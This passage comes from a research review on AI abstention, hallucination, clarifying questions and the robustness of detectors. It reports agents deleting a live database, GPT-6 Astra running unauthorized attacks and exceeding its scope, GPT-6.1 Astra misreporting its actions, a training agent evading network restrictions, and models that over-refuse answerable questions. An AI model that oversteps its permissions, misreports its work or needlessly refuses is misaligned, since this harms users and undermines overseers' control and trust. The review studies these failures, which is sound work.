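The method can also flag good answers. When a model sometimes gave the year a television service started and sometimes the full date, the grouping step treated these as different meanings. Answers to a request to name a French city would have high semantic entropy even for a model that can name hundreds, because the method does not distinguish a lack of knowledge from a question with many right answers.

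Semantic entropy compares answers from one trained model, so it reveals an inductive ambiguity only if that model has divided its probability among the rules that fit the training data. If the model has learned only one of these rules, sampling more answers may never reveal the others.

### How a name comes to seem familiar

A model's internal activations may contain information about uncertainty that its answers don't show. A probe is a small classifier trained to read that information. Farquhar and colleagues trained one to predict, from a model's final internal state, whether the model's answer was correct. The probe's average AUROC was 0.687, and it did worse when tested on a different dataset from the one it was trained on. A probe trained on trivia may therefore be unreliable on medical questions.

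Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for the mechanism that determines whether a model answers a question. They used sparse autoencoders, which break down a network's activations into many directions, only a few of which are active at a time. Some directions indicated whether the model recognized the name of an athlete, movie or other entity as one it could recall facts about. Changing the activity along these directions affected whether the chat version of the model refused to answer. The autoencoders had been trained on the version before chat training, so chat training seems to have reused an existing mechanism. The directions also interfered with the parts of the network that normally retrieve facts about a name.

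This is good evidence that models represent something like familiarity, but a model can recognize a name without having learned the requested fact. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation. All three gave the wrong title and year, and only ChatGPT named the right university. The name may have been familiar enough to suppress a refusal even though the models lacked the title, but this is only a guess because nobody examined their activations.

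Tests with invented terms give some behavioral evidence of the same problem. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked six models about concepts and entities that don't exist. The models hallucinated 16.2% of the time when asked whether a concept existed and 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant. They could therefore often recognize an invented concept when asked directly, yet still explain it when the question presupposed that it existed. Hallucination rates varied widely between models, from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3.

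Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, show a similar gap on mathematical problems. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that these models represent internally whether a problem has a solution but often fail to abstain when it doesn't.

### AbstentionBench

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests abstention on a wide range of questions. It combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones, and divides the reasons for abstaining into six categories. The examples here are simplified.

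| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Is there life on other planets? |
| False premise | When did Einstein win his second Nobel Prize? |
| Stale information | Who won last week's election? |
| Subjective | Is it better to live in a city? |
| Underspecified context | How much of a drug should a dog get, at 5 mg per kg, if nobody gives its weight? |
| Underspecified intent | How tall is the tower, when several are possible? |

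The last two include requests that can reasonably be read in several ways, for which a clarifying question is more appropriate than an admission of ignorance. The benchmark counts both responses as abstention, along with answers that express uncertainty or point out what is missing.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They mainly measured recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. Recall ranged from almost perfect on one dataset of questions with unknown answers to almost zero on a medical dataset with missing information. No model was best on every dataset. Increasing the size of Llama 3.1 from 8 to 405 billion parameters made almost no difference to average recall. A language model classified each response as an abstention or not, and it agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample, so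 small differences in recall mean little.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that training for reasoning made abstention worse. They compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, with the ordinary models they were built from. Abstention recall fell by 24% on average, and it fell even on mathematics and science, the subjects that this training is meant to improve. Some of these questions were ordinary problems with everything but the final question deleted, and the reasoning models often invented the missing information. Letting s1.1 reason for longer improved its accuracy but not its abstention, which sometimes got worse. Changing o1's reasoning effort setting had mixed results.

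The models often expressed uncertainty in their written reasoning and then gave a definite final answer. A system prompt that described when to abstain helped both ordinary and reasoning models decline unanswerable questions, without making them abstain much more on answerable ones. Both findings suggest that the models could recognize more unanswerable questions than they declined to answer. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt, however, that a prompt can fix a basic inability to reason about uncertainty.

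### Training a model to abstain

Developers can train a model on examples where the right response is "I don't know", but which questions those are depends on what the particular model knows. A model trained to say "I don't know" to questions it could answer learns to abstain unnecessarily. Training it to give answers it had no way of knowing may teach it to guess.

Kirichenko and colleagues tracked abstention through the post-training of Tülu 3, a series of models whose developers released copies from each stage. Training on example responses and then on human preferences improved abstention in most categories but worsened it on questions with underspecified contexts, perhaps because the training examples included few of them. The last stage, reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can verify as correct, reduced abstention overall. That fits the account of Kalai and colleagues,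 but the earlier drop on underspecified contexts suggests that gaps in the training examples matter as well as rewards.

Small open models show how hard it is to abstain only when appropriate. In *Know2Guess* (2026), Qwen3-8B abstained on every question where it should have, but also on 36% of the answerable ones. Mistral-Small-3.2-24B abstained on 94% of the questions where it should have and under 4% of the answerable ones. However, it answered only 44% of the answerable questions correctly, so it presumably answered most of the rest wrongly instead of abstaining, even though it usually declined questions that had no answer.

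*KGHaluBench* (2026) compares models with the same amount of knowledge. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both described 38.8% of the subjects correctly, but Llama hallucinated on 30.0% and Gemma on 58.7%, because Llama abstained more. GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer about half of the questions, which would make them frustrating to use if they did the same elsewhere.

### Measurements of 2026 models

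Accuracy alone can't show whether a model guesses. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduced a test of factual knowledge that penalizes wrong answers in *AA-Omniscience*. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which amounts to Kalai and colleagues' rule with t = 0.5. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions.

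The table combines Artificial Analysis's results from April and September 2026 with results from *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a harder version launched in October. The percentages of wrong and missing answers are calculated from the published scores, as are all the figures for Gemini 4 Carbon except its net score and hallucination rate. These calculated figures are approximate because of rounding.

| Model and edition | Correct | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Net score | Hallucination rate |
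|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, April | 57% | 37% | 6% | 20 | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September | 67% | 24% | 9% | 43 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, v1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, v1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 | 11% |

GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy in April but only the third-highest net score, because it answered almost every question. In version 1.1, Fable 5.1 gave the most correct answers, but Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, with less than a quarter as many errors. If each error lost nine points, the gap would be wider, with Fable 5.1 scoring about −130 per 100 questions and Carbon staying above zero. This comparison is a little unfair, since nobody had told the models that errors would be penalized so heavily.

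Carbon still gave wrong answers to about one question in twenty and no full answer to more than a third. The questions are deliberately hard, so both figures would probably be lower in everyday use, but the result falls short of MIRI's standard on both measures.

A low hallucination rate is not enough by itself, because a model that never answers would have a rate of 0%. In September, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. In version 1.1, Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%, but its net score was not among the top three, so it answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly.

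Even so, guessing has become less common in some models. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, the lowest rate was 28%, for Claude 4.5 Haiku, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's was over 84%. The drop from Gemini's rate to Argon's 4% is probably too large for the change in questions to explain. This suggests that developers can change how often a model guesses, as the incentive account would predict.

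Newer models do not always abstain more. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, Mythos 5.1 abstained less than its predecessor when asked factual questions without access to outside sources. It gave more correct and more wrong answers, and its net score was slightly lower, though the difference was within the margin of error.

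The hallucination rates that companies report for their own models call for some caution. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI changed the rate it reported for GPT-6 Astra from 4.2% to 2% on launch day, and the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had corrected the numbers to give its best estimate of the available models' performance. Companies' rates can be compared with those from Artificial Analysis only if both divide the number of errors by the same quantity.

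Questions with false premises also remain a problem. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Mythos Preview rejected false premises 80% of the time, compared with 76% for Claude Opus 4.6. On factual questions in 12 languages, Mythos Preview answered 12.1% incorrectly and said it was unsure about 55.2%.

### Errors that never vary

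Suppose that a widely copied article falsely says sotorasib targets G12D, and that a model learned this in training. All ten sampled answers are G12D, so their semantic entropy is zero. P(True) is likely to be high, because the model judges the answer using the same false information. The drug's name is familiar, so the mechanism Ferrando and colleagues found would not trigger a refusal. Under the scoring rule with t = 0.9, a model that is 99% sure should answer. A probe might do better if false beliefs are detectable in the activations, but training it would require examples of false beliefs that people had already identified.

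Farquhar and colleagues say that their method does not cover such errors, but they argue that confabulations are a main source of wrong answers because semantic entropy did better than a probe that could in principle also detect other errors. This is fairly weak evidence, since the probe was a simple classifier with only 400 training examples per dataset and may have missed many errors it could have learned to detect.

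The theory of hallucination has a similar limit. *Innovation* (2026) explains that in an earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, a fact is any statement that the source of the training documents can produce. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates only if it produces statements that are absent from Wikipedia, so it could repeat every one of Wikipedia's mistakes without hallucinating. Kalai and colleagues' 2025 paper distinguishes true statements from false ones, but its main results assume that the training text contains no errors. The paper discusses false training data only informally, and notes that post-training has reduced some common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

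Those are errors that people already knew about and could correct. To correct a false belief that nobody has noticed, the model needs evidence from outside its training data. Searching for sources can provide some, and studies cited by Kalai and colleagues found that it reduces hallucinations. But if the search finds copies of the same mistaken article, the model will have more reason to be confident in the error.

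## Language models and requests that leave something open

A user can often supply information that is missing from a model's training data. If someone asks who won the national championship, the model can't work out from its knowledge of sport whether they mean tennis or golf, but the person who asked knows. AbstentionBench scores a refusal as highly as a clarifying question, but for a system that acts on a user's behalf, the question is usually better because the work can continue once the user answers.

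The championship question has ambiguous wording. In *QuestBench*, Li, Kim and Wang (2025) distinguish ambiguous wording from a missing fact. In their example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the user asks how many she has now. The question has only one meaning, but the answer depends on how many eggs she started with. A request can also leave out a permission. For example, a user might tell an agent (a language model that can run commands and operate other software) to clear out old files without saying whether that includes files on the company's live servers.

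Missing permissions are the closest of these to MIRI's concern that a system should consult a person before a critical decision. An agent that lacks a fact usually finds that it can't finish the job properly, but one that lacks a permission can finish by doing something the user would have forbidden, and the work may show no sign of the problem. MIRI's cooking robot is in this position when it considers the cat. The instruction to make dinner is compatible with several sets of limits, which differ on only a few actions.

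Those few may be impossible to undo. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an incident at PocketOS, which provided a system that car-rental businesses relied on. An agent was reportedly working on a task in a test environment, but the instruction did not confine it there, and it deleted the company's live database and backups.

### Training a model to ask

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models to Explicitly Handle Ambiguity*, start from the observation that a question seems ambiguous only to a model that knows of more than one possible meaning. A model that has heard of just one national championship has nothing to ask about. Their method therefore uses the model's own "perceived ambiguity":

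1. Collect the questions that the model handles badly.
2. Have the model rewrite each question x as a more specific question x′, using what it knows. Then calculate H(x) − H(x′), where H is the average entropy of the model's word-by-word predictions over the text of a question. If the difference exceeds a threshold, treat x as ambiguous, whatever label people gave it.
3. Pair each ambiguous question with a request for clarification, which is either a stock phrase or one the model writes by comparing x with x′.
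4. Fine-tune the model on these pairs and an equal number of questions it already handled correctly.

For example, the model may rewrite a question about a book as one about the 1932 edition. If H falls from 3.0 to 2.2, the drop of 0.8 exceeds a threshold of 0.5, so the question counts as ambiguous and the request for clarification is "Which edition?" If the model has no information about other editions, the rewriting adds little and H hardly changes.

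Kim and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, which are now very old. Prompting alone worked badly, since a plain prompt produced no requests for clarification and a prompt that mentioned ambiguity produced far too many. Their method improved detection of ambiguous questions by up to 6 points on a measure that also penalizes needless requests. It did better than training on the human labels, with only about 32% of the training data for Llama 2 and 13% for Mistral.

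The stock phrases generally worked better than the specific requests, because specific requests are harder to write. So the more successful version could tell a user that something was unclear, but not what. No version could learn to ask about a meaning that the model didn't know.

Developers can also reward a question by how well the later conversation goes. A simulated user answers, the model finishes the task, and the reward is the difference between that result and the result without asking. If a program passes 40% of its tests when the model guesses and 70% after it hears the answer, the reward is 30 points. An irrelevant question gets no reward, or a negative one if each question carries a small penalty. *Asking What Matters* (2026) uses rewards to train models to ask better questions about software tasks. This training can only be as good as the final score, which may not reflect forbidden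 actions the agent took along the way.

### Whether the question is the right one

Each problem in QuestBench lacks exactly one fact, and the model has to pick from a list the question whose answer would supply it. In the logic problems, the goal is to determine whether an imaginary person has a certain property, given rules such as "if Alice is jittery and strange, then Alice is stubborn". The planning problems involve stacking blocks when the starting arrangement is partly unknown. The rest are school math problems with one number removed.

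The leading models of the time, such as GPT-4o and o1-preview, were over 80% accurate on the math problems but only 40–50% on logic and planning. Part of this gap may come from the number of options, which averaged about 38 for logic and 46 for planning but only a few for math. Models often chose the wrong question even when they could solve the complete version of the problem. In the planning problems, they seldom chose "not sure" when Li, Kim and Wang offered it. Problems with several missing facts are at least as hard, because a model that has found all but one of the facts still has a problem of this kind to solve.

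An agent at work has to come up with its own questions, without a list to choose from. *CONTRA* (2026) scores such free-form questions on 419 incomplete programming tasks and 80 complete ones. The agent can ask at most five questions per task, and a language model compares them with a set of reference questions. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that match a reference question it had not already covered, and recall is the share of reference questions that it covers. If an agent asks four questions and two of them match two of the three reference questions, its precision is 50% and its recall is 67%. Any question about a complete task lowers precision, so an agent can't score well by always asking questions.

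One of the methods in that comparison, ClarifyGPT, samples several programs that might satisfy the request, runs them on the same inputs, and asks the user about any differences in their behavior. Like an ensemble, it misses any mistaken assumption that all the samples share.

Current models ask useful questions when told to. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 tasks built from real software jobs that had each paid at least $4,000. The agent reads an incomplete request and questions a simulated client. One copy of the agent then writes the software, while another answers questions about what the client wants. GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5% on those questions, and its software passed every acceptance test in 67% of the tasks. Claude Opus 5 scored 84.0% on the questions and came second on the software, with 63%. GPT-6 Astra may have had an advantage, because it helped the researchers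 identify the requirements when they built the tasks. The instructions required every agent to clarify the critical details, so the results don't show whether these models would have noticed the gaps unprompted.

Other tests give less direction. *ClarEval* (2026) makes clear programming problems ambiguous by removing information or substituting vague words. It instructs the agent to ask clarifying questions whenever a problem is unclear. *LHAW* (2026) tells the agent that it has a tool for asking the user about missing details, but lets the agent decide whether to use it.

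### How agents handle incomplete instructions

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, compared what happens when different parts of an instruction are missing. They took 48 tasks and removed either the goal, the context (such as which data source to use) or the limits on what the agent may do. They ran five models in each of four harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools). The last column of the table is an estimate of how often agents would have succeeded if users had answered their questions. They calculated it by replacing the result of each run in which an agent asked a question with the same agent's average result on the complete instruction.

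| Missing from the instruction | Task completed | Limits respected | Both | Both, with questions answered (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Limits | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Without the limits, agents completed the task as often as before, but every run that completed it broke at least one of them. The agents can fairly be criticized for hardly ever asking, though not for disobeying, because the request no longer contained the rules they broke. In a scheduling task, for example, Huang and colleagues had deleted the ban on access to protected information. No run succeeded without a question, so the estimated gain of 3.2 points comes entirely from runs in which the agent asked one. Since agents succeed in 76.5% of runs with complete instructions, they probably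 asked in only about 4% of the runs without limits. The same calculation suggests that they asked in nearly a third of the runs with a missing goal.

A reward for good questions could fail if it depended only on completing the task. Agents completed 77.0% of tasks when they knew the limits and 77.5% when they didn't, so asking about limits would not increase the reward.

Ji and colleagues studied language model agents doing routine software maintenance, such as deleting an old branch of a project or rolling back a release. They wrote 32 versions of each of 69 instructions, varying how clearly the instruction stated the action, how precisely it named the target, and whether a mistake would affect a contained system or a shared one. The agents did not need approval for each command. Depending on the model and harness, they acted on the wrong object or went beyond the necessary scope in 27.0%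 to 46.3% of all runs, and in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted.

Most of the damage came from instructions with vague targets. When agents acted on an instruction that named the target exactly, they did the right thing and nothing more 67.9% of the time. With the vaguest references, such as "the old one" when several objects fit, that rate fell to 8.6%.

The share of runs in which an agent asked a question ranged from 1.7% for DeepSeek-v4 to 44.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code. The rate also varied by harness. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, but in 10.5% in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier by offering it as an explicit action. Most of these models were small, and larger ones may behave differently. However, Huang and colleagues also found large differences between harnesses with newer models.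 Agents asked in 26.6% of incomplete tasks in one harness and in 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three.

There is less evidence about agents that work through an ordinary phone or computer screen. *AmbiBench* (2026) tests phone agents on instructions of varying clarity. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) compares three runs on an original instruction with three on a clarified one. Many of the programs that score these tasks require an exact match, such as a specific file name, so some failures that look like a lack of skill may be wrong guesses about details the instruction left out.

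### When a question is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that the agent's best guess is wrong, L the loss if it is wrong, and c the cost of a question, including the user's time. If the answer would settle the matter, asking pays when

pL > c.

Suppose asking a question costs $2. If a wrong guess would cost $50, the agent should ask whenever its guess is more than 4% likely to be wrong. If a wrong guess would erase a database worth $100,000, the agent should ask whenever that chance is above 0.002%, or one in 50,000.

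An agent that followed this rule would ask more often as the possible damage grew. The agents Ji and colleagues tested responded to p but barely to L. They asked more when the target was unclear, but they acted almost as often on shared systems (64.0% of runs) as on contained ones (65.5%). The configuration that asked most often raised its rate of asking only from 42.0% to 47.1%. Ji and colleagues explain that an unclear target suggests an obvious question (which of these did you mean?), whereas danger alone does not point to any missing fact. The rule also can't help an agent that has never thought of the second interpretation. Such an agent takes p to be zero, so no loss is large enough to justify a question.

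Benchmarks that count only successes ignore L, the penalty for a violation. In Ji and colleagues' test, DeepSeek-v4 had the highest rate of safe successes, 36.8%, and also the highest rate of violations, 46.3%. Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code had rates of 21.4% and 27.0%. If a success earns one point and a violation loses L points, DeepSeek-v4 scores higher than Haiku only when L is below 0.8. Deducting a tenth of a point for every question raises that threshold to about 1. If a violation loses ten points and questions carry no penalty, DeepSeek-v4 scores −426 per 100 runs and Haiku scores −249.

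Severe losses may also be too rare to appear in a benchmark. If one task in 10,000 leads an agent to a catastrophic guess, a test of 100 random tasks has a 99% chance of including no such task. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 random tasks without a catastrophe. They can include dangerous tasks on purpose, as Ji and colleagues did, but only for the kinds of danger they have thought of.

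### How often deployed agents stop to ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports on real use of Claude Code. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. On the most complex tasks, it also asked more often than users interrupted it. Cosmic, a software vendor, says in a blog post about the study that on these tasks Claude asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted in 7.1%, where a turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops. Claude's most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35%). It also stopped to clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%) and to get approval before acting (11%).

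This is some evidence that Claude asks more when it has more reason to. But Anthropic warns that Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking unnecessary questions, and that features of the product may affect the numbers. The data also don't show how often Claude failed to ask when it should have, which matters most for MIRI's standard. In a separate sample covering many customers' agents, only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. At that rate, a random sample of 100 actions has a 45% chance of containing no irreversible ones.

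Claude Code's default settings require the user to approve each action, which can catch a missing permission even if the model doesn't notice it. However, users with fewer than 50 sessions turn on automatic approval for everything in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions users do so in over 40%. Users approve 93% of the prompts they do see, according to an Anthropic figure that Ji and colleagues cite. Most of those actions may well have been fine, but if users approve without reading, asking hardly reduces the chance of a mistake and is worth much less than pL. Experienced users do interrupt Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so many of them have probably changed how they supervise it rather than stopped.

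### The GPT-6.1 Astra decision

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). One reason was that, in internal tests, the model tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorized to do without checking with the user. It also sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorization and communication with the user.

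According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model sometimes used external tools or services even when this could be unsafe. It had also become less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. Jain described a trade-off between keeping an agent within its permitted scope and letting it push through obstacles. For instance, a user may want the agent to get around a locked folder or to respect it as a limit.

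These reports establish that OpenAI tests whether a model stays within its authorized scope, and that the company cancelled a release when a model did poorly on this and on honesty about its actions. They rely heavily on one *Wall Street Journal* article and give no failure rates, test tasks or passing score. They also don't show whether the tests stated the limits clearly. A model that overstepped unclear limits needed to recognize the ambiguity and ask, whereas one that overstepped clear limits disregarded them and would have learned nothing new by asking.

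Tests of an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, include examples of disregard. As Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* recounts, the UK's AI Security Institute found that the model completed an unauthorized attack on simulated software suppliers in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute had switched off OpenAI's usual safeguards, and it noted that the model may have behaved differently because it recognized the simulation. (A third model was responsible for an incident on September 20, when an agent in training got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.)

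GPT-6 Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope but took it anyway because it seemed harmless or because nobody had explicitly forbidden it. A conservative rule, which forbids anything not clearly permitted, would exclude such actions if the model followed it. But in some of the tests, the model attacked even though the institute had told it that anything not listed as in scope was off limits.

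## Testing on ordinary novelty and on adversarial inputs

Most of the detectors described so far were not tested on inputs chosen to get past them. The unfamiliar photographs in OpenOOD and the scratched cans in MVTec AD 2 are difficult, but nobody chose them because a particular detector accepts them. MIRI wanted protection that holds when a person or a search chooses inputs in response to the system, so good scores on these tests count towards its standard only if they carry over to such inputs.

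### Four sources of unfamiliar inputs

An unfamiliar picture can reach a tank classifier in at least four ways. Fog may cover the battlefield. Soviet crews may notice which tanks the classifier misses and paint theirs to match. An engineer with a copy of the classifier may design a paint pattern that defeats it. Or a system that includes the classifier may search for the picture with the highest score and end up with a blank white frame.

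Fog is a benign shift because it doesn't depend on how the classifier works. The copied paint, the engineered pattern and the white frame are adversarial shifts because their effect on the classifier is the reason they appear. The white frame is adversarial even though the search has no hostile intent.

The standard benchmarks mostly cover benign shift. OpenOOD and NINCO use new kinds of object, ObjectNet uses odd settings and positions, and MVTec AD 2 adds new lighting. AbstentionBench similarly gives language models unanswerable questions. People who adapt are hard to represent in a benchmark because its inputs are fixed. The nearest substitute is a record of what people have already tried. In *Safetywashing*, for example, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested language models on 1,405 human-written prompts for getting around a chatbot's rules. Attackers with full access appear mainly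 in research on the security of image classifiers. Coste and colleagues and Eisenstein and colleagues studied the system's own search by optimizing answers against learned rewards.

### Why average scores do not transfer

Suppose a detector misses about one in a thousand novel pictures when nobody has selected them. Now suppose that tank crews try disguises at random. The detector stops nearly all the early attempts, but once one crew gets through, the others copy its paint, and the share of disguised tanks that the detector misses rises from 0.1% towards 100%, even though the detector hasn't changed.

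A search has the same effect without any copying. Suppose a system generates n candidate answers and returns the one with the highest learned score. One candidate in 100 is a bad answer that the learned score wrongly ranks above every good one, and the detector removes 99.9% of these. One candidate in 100,000 is then both bad and undetected, and the chance that the system returns such an answer is

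1 − (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ.

| Candidates searched | Chance of returning an undetected bad answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% |
| 100 | 0.1% |
| 12,500 | 12% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.99% |

Coste and colleagues searched up to 12,500 answers at a time. To keep the risk at 1% with a million candidates, the detector could miss only about one bad answer in a million. To show this with 95% confidence, testers would need to run the detector on about three million bad answers without a miss, whereas NINCO contains 5,879 images.

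A high AUROC can completely hide a detector's weakness to adversarial inputs. Suppose a detector gives 99.9% of novel inputs higher novelty scores than every familiar input, and gives the other 0.1% lower scores than every familiar input. Its AUROC is 99.9%, but a search for the novel input with the lowest score will always find one that the detector accepts.

Better average scores still have some value, since a system whose detector misses a tenth as many bad answers can search ten times as many candidates at the same risk. But this assumes that each candidate is a new random draw. An attacker who can study the detector, or an optimizer that learns from its outputs, will usually need far fewer attempts to find a bad answer the detector misses.

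### Ten detectors, tested again

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel it, such as the picture of a panda that a network labelled a gibbon. Attempts to make networks label such images correctly mostly failed, so researchers turned to detecting them and declining to classify them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven recent papers against three kinds of attacker. One didn't know there was a detector, one knew everything about it, and one knew how it was trained but had no copy of it.

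All ten failed. Six were much less effective than researchers had believed, even against the attacker who didn't know about them. Against the fully informed attacker, five gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple images. On color photographs, the altered images that got through still looked the same as the originals.

The easiest test, in which the attacker is unaware of the detector, can be very misleading. One detector caught 98.5% of altered handwritten digits in that test, but an attacker who took it into account succeeded every time and had to change the digits only about 10% more. Carlini and Wagner concluded that the properties researchers had thought were intrinsic to adversarial examples were not. The detectors had apparently learned the signs of particular attacks, a shortcut of the same kind as relying on the hospital's metal token.

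### Tramèr's reduction

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) gives a theoretical reason to expect such failures. He proves that anyone with a detector that withstands alterations up to size ε can build a classifier that withstands alterations up to ε/2 and never abstains.

Call a detector robust on a picture x if it labels x correctly and, for every picture within a distance ε of x, either gives the correct label or rejects the picture. The new classifier receives an altered picture x̂ and works as follows:

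1. Run the detector on x̂. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search the pictures within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it accepts, and return the label it gives that picture.

Suppose the attacker moved x by at most ε/2. The original x then lies within ε/2 of x̂, and the detector accepts it, so the search in step 2 will find at least one accepted picture. Any picture it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x. The detector is robust on x, so it labels that picture correctly. A similar construction turns a robust classifier into a robust detector for alterations twice as large. If computing time is ignored, the option to abstain therefore doubles the size of the attack a model can withstand.

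The main caveat is that the search in step 2 is intractable for a neural network, so the construction doesn't produce a usable classifier. Robust detectors might therefore be practical even if robust classifiers are not. Tramèr doubts this because nobody knows how to turn extra computation into extra robustness. Robustness seems to be limited by data instead. On CIFAR-10, existing methods can already make a network fully robust on its training images, but the robustness doesn't fully extend to new ones. This is reasonable evidence for Tramèr's view, but not proof.

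He recommends using the theorem to check whether published claims are plausible. For 12 of the 14 detectors he examined, the reported results implied a classifier more robust than any known at the time. For example, a detector that David Miller and colleagues proposed in 2019 had a reported accuracy of 75% on CIFAR-10 under attack, while the best classifier reached 30% against attacks half as large. A 2018 detector meant to catch both out-of-distribution inputs and attacks had a reported accuracy of 81%, compared with 59% for the best classifier. Either these researchers had unknowingly made a breakthrough, or their attacks were too weak. Most had tested only fixed attacks that were not adapted to the detector, and later tests broke many of the detectors completely.

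Results for detection and classification were close when researchers proved robustness mathematically instead of testing it. On CIFAR-10, the best proven accuracy was 37% for a detector and 39% for a classifier facing changes half as large.

The theorem applies only to alterations whose size can be measured as a distance. It doesn't cover a sticker placed on a tank, a new kind of vehicle, or a Soviet tank under cloudy rather than sunny skies. But for MIRI's problem, it does remove the easy hope that a system unable to label disguised inputs correctly could at least recognize them and ask. The theoretical guarantees for abstaining learners don't restore that hope in practice, since Rejectron also depends on a search that is intractable for most classes.

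As Zhang and colleagues warned, detectors built for ordinary novelty are easy to defeat too, and OpenOOD doesn't test them against an attacker.

### A contest that allowed abstention

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini, Paul Christiano and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest with rules unusually close to MIRI's standard. A defender would submit a program that classifies a picture as "bird" or "bicycle", or abstains. Attackers would get the program and its training code, and could submit any picture, however different from a real photograph. The defense would lose if the program answered "bicycle" for even one picture that every human judge agreed clearly showed a bird.

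The program was allowed to abstain on every attack, but the rules required it to label at least 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures correctly, so that defenders couldn't win with a program that always abstained. The first defense to survive for 90 days would win half of the prize money.

Brown and colleagues deliberately chose an easy task. Existing classifiers could already label ordinary test pictures of birds and bicycles perfectly, so any remaining difficulty would come from the attackers. They planned a warm-up against three fixed attacks and would open the main contest only after defenses had conclusively beaten all three. They expected many warm-up entries to be tailored to those attacks and to fail against others. For example, a defense against small changes to every pixel may fail when the image is slightly rotated.

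Even a winning program would have met only part of MIRI's standard. A system that judged a thousand ordinary pictures a day and abstained on a fifth of them would ask 200 questions a day, and 90 days without an error is evidence of safety but doesn't guarantee it. The contest also excluded pictures that people find ambiguous, and it didn't test whether a program could recognize that its training data had left a question open. Still, surviving the contest would be much better evidence of robustness to adversarial shift than a high AUROC, because attackers could keep searching for a single picture that the program got wrong.

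### Outputs produced for unusual reasons

Detectors usually check whether an input looks strange. In 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, proposed checking whether the model produced its output in a strange way. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* explains the idea with a diamond in a vault and a model that predicts what the security cameras will show. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", which means getting a model to reveal what it knows.) In all the training examples, the cameras show the diamond because it is there. Later, the model predicts that the cameras will show the diamond after a new sequence of events, and the owner wants to know whether the diamond will really be there or someone will have tampered with the cameras.

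The method would first find an explanation of how the model's internal calculations lead it to predict a visible diamond on the training examples, then check whether that explanation still accounts for each new prediction of a visible diamond. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the pictures look the same as before, but the model predicts them through different internal calculations. If f(x) is some property of the model's output, the method would measure how much of the difference between f(x) and its average can be explained by the factors that made f vary in training.

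Unlike OOD detection, this method would ignore a strange input that the model processes in the normal way, and flag an ordinary-looking one that triggers something new inside the model. If it worked, it could catch a model that behaves well during training and then turns against its operators, even if the input that sets it off is unremarkable.

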